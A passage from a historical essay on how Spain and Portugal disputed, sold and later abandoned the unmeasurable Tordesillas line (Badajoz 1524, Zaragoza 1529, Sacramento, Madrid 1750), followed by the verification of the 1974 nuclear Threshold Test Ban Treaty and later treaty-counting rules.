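Castile also managed its evidence. Charles ordered his deputies to agree on their answers in advance and to "speak with one mouth". On 23 May his attorney took statements from survivors of Magellan's voyage to prove that Castile had taken possession of the islands. Bañas Llanos notes that the questions contained the answers and that all the witnesses agreed. The Portuguese alleged that Castile had altered its only globe and map.

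She also quotes a confidential letter of 7 May, in which Charles told his lawyers to make it appear that Castile had done everything to carry out the agreement. In her reading, the rest of the conference was apparently a performance for the Portuguese. Charles could also have meant that Castile should be scrupulous about its obligations, but the fleet in preparation makes her reading more likely.

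Modern Spanish historians do not defend Castile's figures. Alfonso Mola and Martínez Shaw, in *La exploración española del Pacífico en el siglo XVI*, call its interpretations self-interested and say that the imprecision of longitude shielded them from challenge. Sánchez Martínez (2009), in *De la ‘cartografía oficial’ a la ‘cartografía jurídica’*, describes official mapmaking under both crowns as a science wholly at the court's disposal. The experts at Badajoz were royal servants, and their oath did little to make them independent.

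### Portugal's offer and Colón's opinion

On 30 May, a day before the deadline, the Portuguese deputy Francisco de Melo proposed that the two sides stop comparing globes and observe the sky. He listed four methods, two using the Moon's distance from a star or from the Sun and another using lunar eclipses. The record describes the remaining method obscurely, and an astronomer whose comments Blair and Robertson published guessed that it meant measuring a distance on the ground and converting it to degrees. The Portuguese asked to extend the conference through June, or for as long as the work required.

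Castile's deputies refused, answering that a month was too short for such methods, that the methods fell outside the treaty, and that the Portuguese only wanted delay. They were right that a month was too short, because someone would have had to observe from the Moluccas, and Magellan's fleet had taken more than two years to get there. They also had reason to suspect delay, because any extension would have kept Charles's ships in port by prolonging the ban on voyages. But the Portuguese replied on 31 May with the most accurate statement anyone made at the conference, that the difference between the globes proved nothing because all the globes and maps were probably wrong.

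Hernando Colón, who read out Castile's refusal, had written much the same thing seven weeks earlier. In an opinion dated 13 April, he began with the size of the Earth, which the experts would need to know before they could divide it. The authorities he listed put the circumference anywhere from 5,100 leagues, his father's figure, to Aristotle's 12,500. Measuring distance at sea was also unreliable, because a pilot's estimate of a day's run depended on the currents, how clean the hull was, and whether the sails were old or new, wet or dry. To help, he designed a device like a mill wheel that would turn as the ship moved and drop a small lead ball after a set number of turns, so that the crew could count the balls to find the distance.

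Colón concluded that neither side could convince an opponent who was determined to evade the point, and that "no sentence can at the present time be passed upon this case". He said the two crowns should first agree on an expedition to measure the length of a degree, then choose ships and men to measure longitude by the best methods available and mark where the demarcation began and ended.

He also doubted that his colleagues understood the treaty. In a memorandum of 27 April he complained that everyone assumed the kings had divided the world into equal halves, although the 1494 text did not say so. He had asked Castile's lawyers for a ruling two weeks earlier and was still waiting, so on this point the Castilian experts had no agreed definition of what they were measuring.

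None of these doubts reached the final vote. On 31 May Colón read out Castile's unanimous opinion that the Moluccas lay 210 degrees east of the line, 30 degrees inside the Castilian half, and he and the other five signed it. The Portuguese rejected it and offered to present more arguments the next day, after the deadline. Castile's senior lawyer had already refused an extension, and the conference ended.

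### A judge or a better measurement

A neutral judge could have prevented much of the waste by ruling in an afternoon on the order of the questions, the starting island and which side was the plaintiff, and by ordering both sides to produce their charts. But he would still have had to choose between 137 and 183 degrees. Averaging the two figures gives 160, which puts the islands just inside the Castilian half from either starting island. A fair-minded judge using the evidence at Badajoz could therefore easily have given the Moluccas to the wrong crown.

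A longitude measurement with an error of less than five degrees would have shown which crown owned the Moluccas under either reading of the treaty. Repeated eclipse observations from the islands could have been that accurate, but they would have taken years, and the experts had seven weeks.

For the Moluccas, then, measurement mattered more than a judge, but only because of where the islands lay. Had they been between the antimeridians counted from Sal and from Santo Antão, even a perfect measurement would have left both sides with a case, and only a judge could have decided it. A judge was also hard to get because, as the Portuguese attorneys pointed out in April, kings recognised no superior and nobody could force them into court.

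The abandoned plan for three ships would have supplied both, with papal experts to break ties and astronomers observing from the Moluccas. But it would have taken years, and Charles did not intend to wait. His new fleet sailed for the islands in July 1525.

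## Settling without a measurement: Zaragoza in 1529 and Madrid in 1750

Five years after the Badajoz conference failed, Spain and Portugal settled their dispute over the Moluccas without finding out where the islands were. Their crews had been fighting over the islands in the meantime. In 1749, when the argument had moved to South America, the Spanish naval officers Jorge Juan and Antonio de Ulloa reported in *Dissertación Histórica, y Geográphica sobre el Meridiano de Demarcación* that the Spaniards on Tidore and Gilolo had seldom been able to get help, while the Portuguese on Ternate had often received reinforcements. Charles was also short of money for his European wars. On 22 April 1529 his deputies and Portugal's signed the Treaty of Zaragoza, in which he sold his claim to the islands for 350,000 gold ducats.

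Many of Charles's subjects opposed such a deal. In 1523 the Cortes, the Spanish parliament, had asked him to keep the islands, and he had promised to make no agreement over them that harmed the kingdom. The Cortes asked again in 1528 and got a vaguer answer. In the treaty he used his absolute royal power to cancel a similar petition of 1525, along with any law that stood in the way.

### A sale without an admission

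In the text that Blair and Robertson print, Charles sells whatever rights he "holds and could hold" in the Moluccas. The sale did not require him to prove that the islands were his, or John III of Portugal to admit it. A buyer who thinks the seller owns nothing can still sign such a contract, because he is paying to end the dispute.

Charles or any successor could void the sale at any time by returning the full 350,000 ducats, and each crown would then have exactly the claim it had before. Juan and Ulloa describe the deal as a pawn, which is close to how it worked. To keep the buy-back meaningful, Portugal agreed not to enlarge its fort in the Moluccas or build another within 20 leagues, although it could repair the one it had.

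The negotiators also ruled out a later challenge to the price. Under Roman law, a seller who had received less than half the fair price could ask to have the sale undone. Charles therefore declared that experts had told him his rights were worth far more than Portugal was paying, and he gave John the difference as a gift.

### The line and the sealed charts

The negotiators were careful to define the new line more precisely than the 1494 treaty had defined the old one. They drew it from pole to pole, 297.5 leagues east of the Moluccas, and counted 17.5 leagues to a degree at the equator, which made the distance exactly 17 degrees. They also named two places on the line, the islands of Santo Tomé and Las Velas. Spanish sailors used the second name for the islands around Guam, so a crew that sighted them would know it had reached the boundary without finding its longitude.

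By modern measurements Guam lies about 17.4 degrees east of the Moluccas, so the treaty's distance was right to within half a degree. The experts of 1524 had disagreed by 46 degrees, but they were measuring from the Atlantic, nearly halfway round the world. The treaty measured between two places that Magellan's crews had visited within a few months of each other.

The text contains a small inconsistency. The negotiators also described the line as 19 degrees from the Moluccas on a course of northeast by east, and equated this with "almost seventeen degrees" at the equator. A ship on that course would end up only about 16 degrees further east (19 × sin 56¼° = 15.8). A court could have spent years resolving the difference, but the treaty placed the line wherever an agreed chart showed it.

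Within 30 days, two people from each side were to make two identical copies of the chart that Spanish fleets used, which the House of Trade in Seville kept. They would mark the Moluccas where Spanish sailors placed them and draw the line 17 degrees to the east. Both kings would sign and seal the charts, and each would keep one. If nobody could find the Seville chart, the same four people would draw new charts within a month. For as long as the contract lasted, the islands would count as lying where the charts put them, "although in truth it is situated more or less distance eastward".

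This is a stipulated value, one that the parties agree to treat as true whether or not it is. If the Seville chart placed the Moluccas ten degrees too far east, the line on the chart would also be ten degrees too far east, still 17 degrees from the islands. The parties could accept a wrong longitude because the bargain did not depend on it. Portugal could even accept a Spanish chart, which presumably put the islands in Spain's half, because it was conceding that position only for the purposes of the sale.

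Stipulating the line's position did not help a captain find his own, so the negotiators allowed for honest mistakes. A Spanish crew that crossed the line in ignorance, or because of a storm, would suffer no penalty if it left once its position was clear or the weather allowed. Portuguese captains could punish a crew only with proof that it had crossed deliberately. The Spanish crown faced a much heavier penalty, losing the right to buy the islands back if Charles sent ships across the line or allowed others to go.

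### Who would repay whom

The question of ownership remained open, but only Portugal could raise it. If John gave notice, each king would appoint three astronomers and three pilots, who would meet on the frontier within four months and decide the matter under the treaty of 1494. The table shows where the islands and the money would go in each case.

| What happens | Who has the Moluccas | Who has the 350,000 ducats |
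|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | Portugal | Spain |
| Spain repays without a verdict | Disputed, as before 1529 | Portugal |
| The experts find for Spain | Portugal, until Spain repays | Spain, until it repays |
| The experts find for Portugal | Portugal | Portugal, within four years |
| Spain sends ships across the line | Portugal, permanently | Spain |

Spain had to pay after either verdict, either to get the islands or because it had sold something it never owned. Portugal risked little by asking for a verdict. If Portugal lost, Spain could take the islands for 350,000 ducats, which it could do anyway, but Spain's disputed claim would become a clear title.

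The panel was a copy of the one that had just failed. It again had no umpire, and the experts were to work out "the manner of ascertaining the right" when they met. But a deadlock would have done much less damage than in 1524, when it left Charles free to send his fleet, because under the Zaragoza treaty the sale would have stayed in force.

The negotiators put more thought into checking cargoes. If a ship brought spices into either kingdom, the local crown had to impound them in the names of both kings without waiting for a complaint, unless the spices belonged to the king of Portugal. If the cargo turned up in a neutral port, either king could ask the authorities there to hold it. Two or four ships, half from each side and carrying equal numbers of sworn men, would then sail to the place the spices were said to come from and find out whose side of the line it was on.

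Spain could get the cargo only if the place was on its side of the line and produced enough of the spice to account for the shipment. Without the second test, a trader could have bought cloves in the Moluccas and claimed they came from an island in the Spanish zone. Spain could not send anyone else to the place until the inspectors reported.

Like the caravels of 1494, these ships would have had to sail a long way with mixed crews. However, the inspection began only when there were spices to inspect, and the spices stayed in a warehouse while it went on. Portugal could not watch the whole Pacific, but cloves had to be sold somewhere, and a port official could recognise them without knowing any astronomy. The arrangement favoured Portugal, whose king's own spices were exempt.

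### The Atlantic line and the Philippines

The treaty of 1494 stayed in force except where the new one changed it, so the position of the demarcation line in the Atlantic was as uncertain as before. The kings had also not agreed that each should have half the world. Princeton University Library's *Lines of Demarcation* puts Portugal's share after 1529 at about 191 degrees and Spain's at about 169, though the uncertainty about the Atlantic line means these figures could be off by four degrees either way.

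The new line did not keep Spain out of the Philippines, which lie west of it, in the area that Spain had promised not to enter. Spain began to settle them in 1565. Manila is more than 23 degrees west of the line, too far for any navigator to have honestly doubted which side it was on, so poor measurement does not explain the settlement. But the treaty did not name the Philippines, and the system of impounding cargoes covered only spices, of which the islands had few. The stated penalty was also weak, since Spain would lose only the right to buy back the Moluccas, which it had shown little sign of wanting to use.

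Portugal did not drive the Spaniards out of the Philippines, and from 1580 to 1640 the same king ruled both countries. Portugal raised the matter again after Spain recognised its independence in 1668. A historian quoted in *A Demarcação da Raia Divisória do Tratado de Tordesilhas e a Devolução* (Brandão, 2019) says that the Portuguese regent, Pedro, asked Spain either to hand over the islands or to return the 350,000 ducats. Spain did neither. In this account, Pedro then looked for compensation on the other side of the world.

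### Sacramento and the conference of 1681–82

In January 1680 the governor of Rio de Janeiro, Manuel Lobo, landed 200 soldiers and a few families on the north bank of the River Plate and founded Colonia do Sacramento. The nearest Portuguese settlement, Laguna, was some 850 kilometres up an empty coast, while Spanish Buenos Aires was about 40 kilometres across the water. Portugal wanted a base for smuggling, because Spanish silver came through Buenos Aires. Seven months later the governor of Buenos Aires destroyed the colony and captured the survivors, including Lobo. Pedro withdrew his ambassador from Madrid and gave Spain 20 days to make amends or face war.

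Spain gave way in a provisional treaty of 7 May 1681, which Juan and Ulloa summarise. The Portuguese could return to Sacramento while experts decided which side of the 1494 line it was on. They could build shelters of earth but nothing in stone, and could not bring in more people or weapons. The experts had three months, and the two crowns at last agreed on a tie-breaker. If the experts disagreed, the pope would rule within a year.

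The conference opened on 4 November 1681 on the Caya, the same border river as in 1524, and again alternated between Badajoz and Elvas. With land in America at stake, the Portuguese now wanted to count from the western edge of Santo Antão, while the Spaniards preferred São Nicolau, near the middle of the Cape Verde islands. This time the commissioners avoided delay by having their geographers calculate the line from both points. Both teams agreed that 370 leagues came to just over 22 degrees.

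The Spanish and Portuguese geographers disagreed about the width of the Atlantic. The Spanish used Dutch charts, arguing that the Dutch were neutral and had sailed to Brazil for years while they occupied part of it. The Portuguese used a chart by their countryman João Teixeira. In the table, Cape Santa María is the headland at the mouth of the Plate, nearly four degrees east of Sacramento. If the line falls east of Sacramento, the colony is Spanish. The last row uses modern positions.

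| Calculation | Line counted from Santo Antão | Line counted from the middle of the islands |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, lowest estimate | 0°50′ east of the cape | 2°43′ east of the cape |
| Spanish, middle estimate | 3°47′ east of the cape | 5°40′ east of the cape |
| Portuguese | 13 leagues west of Sacramento | 19 leagues east of Sacramento |
| Modern positions | about 7° east of the cape | about 8° east of the cape |

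The choice of starting island had not affected the outcome in 1524, but on Portugal's own chart it determined who owned Sacramento. A gap in a treaty's wording that was harmless in one dispute may therefore decide a later one, and the treaty's drafters cannot know which disputes will arise.

Every calculation also put the line too far west, so even the Spanish geographers erred in Portugal's favour, by two to six degrees. Sacramento is actually about ten and a half degrees, or more than 900 kilometres, on the Spanish side of the line.

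Juan and Ulloa distrusted Teixeira's chart because he had drawn it when Portugal founded the colony, and because the official who approved it, Manuel Pimentel, was one of the Portuguese geographers at the conference. Juan and Ulloa are partisan, but the conflict of interest is plain. For the coast from eastern Brazil to the Plate, the Spanish team had avoided this kind of problem by using sailing directions by Pimentel's father, which Pimentel himself had published that year.

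Juan and Ulloa also blamed both teams for relying on charts when astronomers in Paris and London were already fixing longitudes by observation. This is a little harsh, because the geographers had only three months, too short for an expedition to the Plate and back. The talks closed without agreement on 22 January 1682. The question should then have gone to the pope, and the treaty allowed another year for his ruling, but the year ran out without anyone using it. The two officers suggest that both crowns had lost interest.

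Brandão thinks they had never wanted an answer. He argues that the survey was a pretext that let Spain return the colony without losing face. Both crowns profited from smuggling on the Plate, and Spain preferred not to discuss lines of longitude for fear of losing the Philippines. His evidence about motives is circumstantial. But he shows that in 1534 the Portuguese crown had put the southern limit of its own territory near Laguna, close to where the most generous modern reading of the 1494 treaty puts it. Portuguese officials therefore had good reason to know that Sacramento was well outside their zone. The unused appeal to the pope also fits his theory.

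The colony soon had another undefined boundary. Spain captured the colony in 1705 and returned it in 1715, together with its "territory", under one of the treaties of Utrecht. Calvo's *Colección completa de los tratados, convenciones, capitulaciones, armisticios y otros actos diplomáticos* includes a later memorandum by the Spanish minister Grimaldi on the resulting dispute. Portugal took the territory to mean the whole north bank of the Plate, while Spain took it to mean the land within range of the colony's guns.

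### Delisle's longitudes

By then astronomers could measure longitude on land by watching the moons of Jupiter. A moon that passes into the planet's shadow vanishes at the same moment for everyone who can see it. The astronomer Cassini had published tables predicting these eclipses in Paris time, so an observer abroad needed only a telescope and the local time to find the longitude. An error of one minute in the time shifted the result by only a quarter of a degree.

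On 27 November 1720 Guillaume Delisle, geographer to the king of France, presented the Paris Academy of Sciences with a corrected map of the world. He had fixed as many places as he could from astronomical observations and filled in the rest from sailors' distances. Oliveira and Cintra (2019), in *A reforma cartográfica de Delisle*, compared 26 points on his map of South America with their modern positions. His longitudes were wrong by less than a quarter of a degree on average, with a typical scatter of about one degree either way.

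Delisle applied his results to the treaty of 1494 and concluded that the Moluccas lay 7 degrees inside the Portuguese half, although ordinary charts put them 14 degrees inside the Spanish half. Portugal had therefore paid 350,000 ducats for islands that were already on its side. Oliveira and Cintra attribute the line he used to the Treaty of Zaragoza, but the 7-degree figure only makes sense for the antimeridian.

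In South America the same method favoured Spain. Delisle placed Cape Santa María 4 degrees on the Spanish side of the line and Cape North, at the mouth of the Amazon, 3 degrees 20 minutes on the same side. His longitude for the mouth of the Plate was wrong by more than 2 degrees in Portugal's favour, so the true position was worse for Portugal than he thought.

King João V of Portugal asked at once for a copy of Delisle's paper. A manuscript of it survives in the Lisbon archives, and somebody has underlined the passage about the Plate. João evidently did not want to rely on a Frenchman's measurements of his empire, so he then hired two Italian astronomers, Carbone and Capassi, and ordered new instruments. He sent Capassi to Brazil with another Jesuit, Diogo Soares, to measure longitudes there.

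Portugal could now have asked for a new panel under the treaty of 1529 and demanded its money back, with far better evidence than anyone had in 1524. But under the same line, Portugal would have lost land in America, where its settlers were moving ever deeper into the Spanish half, and Spain would have lost the Philippines.

The Portuguese ambassador Luís da Cunha therefore began in the 1720s to argue for a frontier based on later treaties and possession. Sacramento, for instance, was Portuguese under the treaty of 1715, which Delisle had not mentioned. Da Cunha's principle was *uti possidetis*, a term from Roman law meaning that each party keeps what it holds.

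Spain, meanwhile, became keener on measurement. While working in Peru, Ulloa had planned to travel home down the Amazon and take the observations needed to fix the line. Other duties prevented him, and the French academician La Condamine made the journey instead. In 1749 Juan and Ulloa wrote that they were content with this because nobody could accuse a Frenchman of favouring Spain. They used his results and a French chart to argue that the Portuguese had occupied nearly 400 leagues of Spanish land along the Amazon.

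The two crowns could now have located the line of 1494. An error of a degree or two would have mattered little, because the Portuguese settlements lay so far beyond the line. For more than two centuries, longitude had been so hard to find that each side could believe, or pretend, that the line favoured it. Accurate longitudes ended that uncertainty and showed that, in America, the line would require Portugal to give up an enormous area, which it had no intention of doing.

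### Rivers in place of a meridian

On 13 January 1750 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Madrid, which abandoned the papal grant of 1493 and the treaties of Tordesillas and Zaragoza as the basis for dividing their possessions. In general, each side would keep what it occupied, and the border would follow rivers and mountains. Portugal kept most of the Amazon basin and recognised the Philippines as Spanish. It also agreed to exchange Sacramento for seven Jesuit mission villages east of the Uruguay River.

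People on the spot can see a river, just as they can see the islands on the Zaragoza line. If the map shows the river in the wrong place, the border is still the river. But the negotiators in Madrid had to use a map to decide what to trade. They used the Mapa das Cortes, drawn up in 1749 under the Portuguese statesman Alexandre de Gusmão. Historians have long suspected him of having the interior of Brazil moved eastward, which would have made the land Portugal was gaining beyond the old line look smaller than it was.

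Da Cunha had earlier worked on a similar map with the French mapmaker d'Anville. In the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the historian Júnia Ferreira Furtado says that this map "invented" a continental Brazil by drawing its borders where Portugal preferred them. If Gusmão did distort the Mapa das Cortes, Spain was misled about what it was giving away. In 1529, by contrast, both kings knew that the sealed charts might be wrong and agreed that it would not matter.

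The treaty also provided for commissions to mark the border on the ground, and these set out, unlike the caravels planned in 1494. Andrade (1951) follows the southern party in *Conflictos hispano-lusitanos en Sur América*. It put up its first marker at Castillos Grandes, on the Atlantic coast, but when it moved inland the Guaraní of the seven missions resisted. They had not been consulted about the exchange and refused to leave their homes. The Spanish and Portuguese armies joined forces and slaughtered them at Caibaté in 1756. The Portuguese commissioner then returned to Rio de Janeiro without handing over Sacramento, and the work stopped. The two crowns annulled the treaty in 1761.

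Spain now returned to the demarcation line of 1494. In the 1776 memorandum that Calvo prints, Grimaldi proposed that the two crowns determine the line by astronomical observation and return whatever territory they held on the wrong side. He told the Portuguese ambassador that neither court had any decent excuse left for refusing. The proposal was technically sound, and 250 years earlier it would have been the best offer available. But the two countries were already fighting in South America, and in 1777 a Spanish force of 19,000 soldiers captured Sacramento. The First Treaty of San Ildefonso, signed later that year, gave Sacramento to Spain and otherwise restored most of the Madrid border.

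The new boundary commissions found that rivers could be uncertain boundaries too. The Spanish commissioner Félix de Azara spent years on the southern frontier. According to the introduction to his official letters, printed in 1836, the negotiators had run the border along two rivers, the Igurey and the Corrientes, that either did not exist or were not where the treaty put them. Further north, the only technical expert left on one Spanish commission was an engineer with no training in astronomy, who had to accept whatever positions the Portuguese gave him.

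Azara proposed two real rivers to replace the missing ones. But his proposal was a guess, so the Portuguese could offer a different one, and they were in no hurry to agree, because as long as the argument lasted they kept the land they had occupied.

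## Writing the measuring method into a treaty: the nuclear test limit

On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kilotons. As in 1494, the parties signed before either could check the limit well, and Soviet tests soon seemed to break it. But these two governments repaired their treaty by agreeing in detail on how to measure yields, which took them 16 years.

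### A number chosen at a summit

In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) recalled that the two delegations were instructed to draft the text but leave the number blank for Nixon and Brezhnev to settle when they met. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then raised the figure to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on at least that much.

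Foreign seismic stations could have monitored compliance with any of the three figures, so ease of checking did not determine which one was chosen. The highest figure interfered least with the American weapons programme. The limit also took effect only in 1976, and before then the United States tested prototypes at roughly two to seven times the threshold.

The kiloton was better defined than the league had been. It originally meant the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, which was vague because measurements of TNT's energy vary and there are three kinds of ton. American scientists had fixed it at 10¹² calories during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union used the same value. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, yield includes only the energy that an explosion releases promptly, and "prompt"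 had no generally accepted definition. The resulting differences were probably slight.

### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away record them. Analysts usually start with the P wave, which arrives first, and calculate its magnitude:

magnitude = log₁₀(A/T) + a correction for distance

Here A is the height of the wave in nanometres and T is the length of one cycle in seconds. They average the results from many stations and convert the average to a yield with a second formula:

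magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield) + a correction for the test site

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests and some French ones in the Sahara, so the formula fitted the Nevada test site.

The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

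That sounds small, but the scale is logarithmic. Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, a typical value for large tests, and that the difference between the sites is 0.35. Without a site correction, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would read as

150 × 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 440 kilotons.

American officials had seen this effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave 300.

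### The accusations

Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. The US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. President Carter's administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims.

In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for the Soviet site. But they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. With half the correction, the legal 150-kiloton test in the example above would be estimated at about 257 kilotons. This choice reduced the chance that an illegal test would pass as legal, but raised the chance that a legal one would look like cheating.

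The government increased the correction several times over the following decade, but the Reagan administration still repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found that some methods put about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 above the limit, and that the same methods put about as many American tests above it. Statistical studies, including one at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet results were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Livermore's finding is especially credible because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to defend the treaty.

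The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the signing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Soviet Union may have moved its bigger tests there from the Arctic.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed any further limits on testing exaggerated the uncertainty to delay new limits. Neither author was neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted a complete test ban. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their work is not independent of that study. But their account of the site correction rests on physics that few seismologists disputed.

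### When a permitted test reads as a violation

Even with the right site correction, measurements scatter. In the 1980s the US government put the uncertainty of its measurements at a factor of 2, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half of them between 118 and 190. The table shows how often a test would be measured above the limit if the scatter is random and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the distribution seismologists use.

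| True yield | Reads above 150 kt, factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kt | 13% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 125 kt | 30% | 19% | 9% |
| 150 kt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 kt | 79% | 92% | 98% |
| 300 kt | 97.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A 125-kiloton test is well below the 150-kiloton limit, but with a measurement uncertainty of a factor of 2, it reads as a violation three times in ten. Better instruments reduce that risk, but a test at exactly 150 kilotons would still read high half the time. Weapons designers had strong reasons to test close to the limit, so some readings above it were inevitable.

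The bottom row shows the risk a country would take by cheating. A 300-kiloton test has only one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. Robert Barker, a Pentagon official, gave senators a different impression in 1987 when he told them that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300.

The Office of Technology Assessment's calculation that three such tests would all escape notice only once in 64,000 tries is too reassuring, because it assumes that each test's error is independent. The same study attributed most of the uncertainty to the site correction, which shifts the estimate for every test at a site in the same direction. If the Americans had overcorrected and the Soviet government had known it, the Soviet Union could have cheated repeatedly, so the error in the site correction was the most important one to remove.

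### The allowance for slight breaches

Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for 150 kilotons may exceed that by accident. The two governments had an oral understanding about such accidents. In 1976 Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, instructed the American ambassador in Moscow to confirm its terms (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*). "One or two slight unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States would also review each breach to make sure it was not part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

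The ambassador was not to commit his government to any particular size of breach, so "slight" had no numerical definition. The United States planned to keep testing at design yields up to the full 150 kilotons, which made accidental breaches likely.

The understanding covered bombs that exceeded their planned yield. It did not say what should happen if a bomb stayed within the limit but the other side's instruments read high, and the two governments later argued about this. The count of about ten high readings since 1974 works out to less than one a year for the Soviet Union, which was within the number allowed. But the allowance could not settle the argument while the two sides disagreed about how far the tests had exceeded the limit, or whether they had exceeded it at all.

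### Measuring at the test site

The obvious solution was to calibrate the Soviet site by recording the waves from a few explosions whose yields the Americans knew. The 1974 negotiators had provided for this. Each side would give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, but only once the treaty was ratified. The US Senate held off on ratifying it, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. This delayed the data that would have reduced their doubts, and the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

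Even then, the United States would have had to trust the Soviet figures, because the original treaty gave it no way to check them. Calibration based on those figures would have let it measure yields but not verify them.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons.

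CORRTEX also requires foreign technicians and equipment at the site for each test, and it cannot detect a secret test elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods would reach the same factor of 1.3 once the site was calibrated. The two sides could therefore use CORRTEX on a few tests to calibrate the seismometers, and then send the technicians home. In 1974 American officials had considered a factor of 2 adequate. They now asked for 1.3, and many people suspected they had chosen this standard because CORRTEX could meet it.

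In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The two governments agreed to explode one bomb in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, with both sides taking measurements on site (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). The first test took place on 17 August 1988. In a statement that day, President Reagan presented the experiment as a step towards agreement on verification (Reagan Library, 1988).

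*The Washington Post* reported that two CORRTEX measurements of the Nevada test had come out at about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit. American officials insisted that the explosion had been legal, and the Soviet news agency TASS agreed, reporting that distant Soviet seismometers had measured the planned 140 kilotons. Both CORRTEX readings are consistent with that yield, since with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton test can read anywhere from 108 to 182. Still, the method that the United States was recommending to improve verification had put a permitted American test over the limit.

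The Semipalatinsk test followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, estimated its yield from seismic waves at 113 kilotons, using calibration curves that predated the test. In a statement on the day of the test, Reagan said that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). "Nonintrusiveness" was an overstatement, because the method brought several dozen Soviet scientists to the Nevada site.

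New protocols followed in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons, but when one side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could now measure the shock wave on site or use seismic stations inside the testing side's territory. For planned tests above 35 kilotons, the other side could also send inspectors to examine the rock.

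The agreed method came too late to have much effect, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

Some evidence suggests that a less intrusive system would have been enough. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and a seismic station in Norway had good records of four recent ones. All four measurements fell within a factor of 1.3. But four points are few, and the US government refused to release the other yields it had received.

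The Office of Technology Assessment also suggested that the parties could instead begin with a limit of 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor well, and install a network good enough to monitor a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons. They would then lower the limit as the network proved reliable. This would have tied the limit to what the instruments could do. The office also warned against putting a limit just below the yield of an especially valuable test, because a small breach would then bring a large benefit.

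### Counting launchers instead of warheads

Negotiators on long-range nuclear weapons faced a different problem, because satellites can photograph missile silos and bombers but not the warheads inside them. Under the START treaty of 1991, the parties therefore counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, whatever it actually carried. That number was set by agreement, like the position of the Moluccas on the signed charts of 1529.

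The rule was convenient but inaccurate, especially for bombers. The first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although the treaty let them carry up to 20. The New START treaty of 2010 went further and counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). It did so because bombers are not normally kept loaded with nuclear weapons, so a count of the weapons on board would have come to about zero. But a country could comply with the limit and still have far more warheads available for its bombers than the official total showed.

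For missiles, the negotiators of New START chose accuracy instead in 2010. The treaty counted the warheads actually mounted on each deployed missile, so each side had to let the other's inspectors into its missile bases to check the declared number on a missile they picked. New START expired in February 2026, and the Trump administration declined to keep observing it, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

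### The edge of the continental shelf

A coastal state has the sole right to the oil, gas and minerals of its continental shelf, the submerged edge of the land. Under the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, the shelf extended to a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, as far as the depth of the water "admits of the exploitation" of the seabed's resources. A sounding line is enough to measure the 200-metre limit, but the second test depended on the state of engineering, so better drilling rigs could move the boundary farther out to sea. The drafters also left unclear whose rigs counted and whether the drilling had to be profitable. On the broadest reading, coastal states could eventually have divided up the whole ocean floor.

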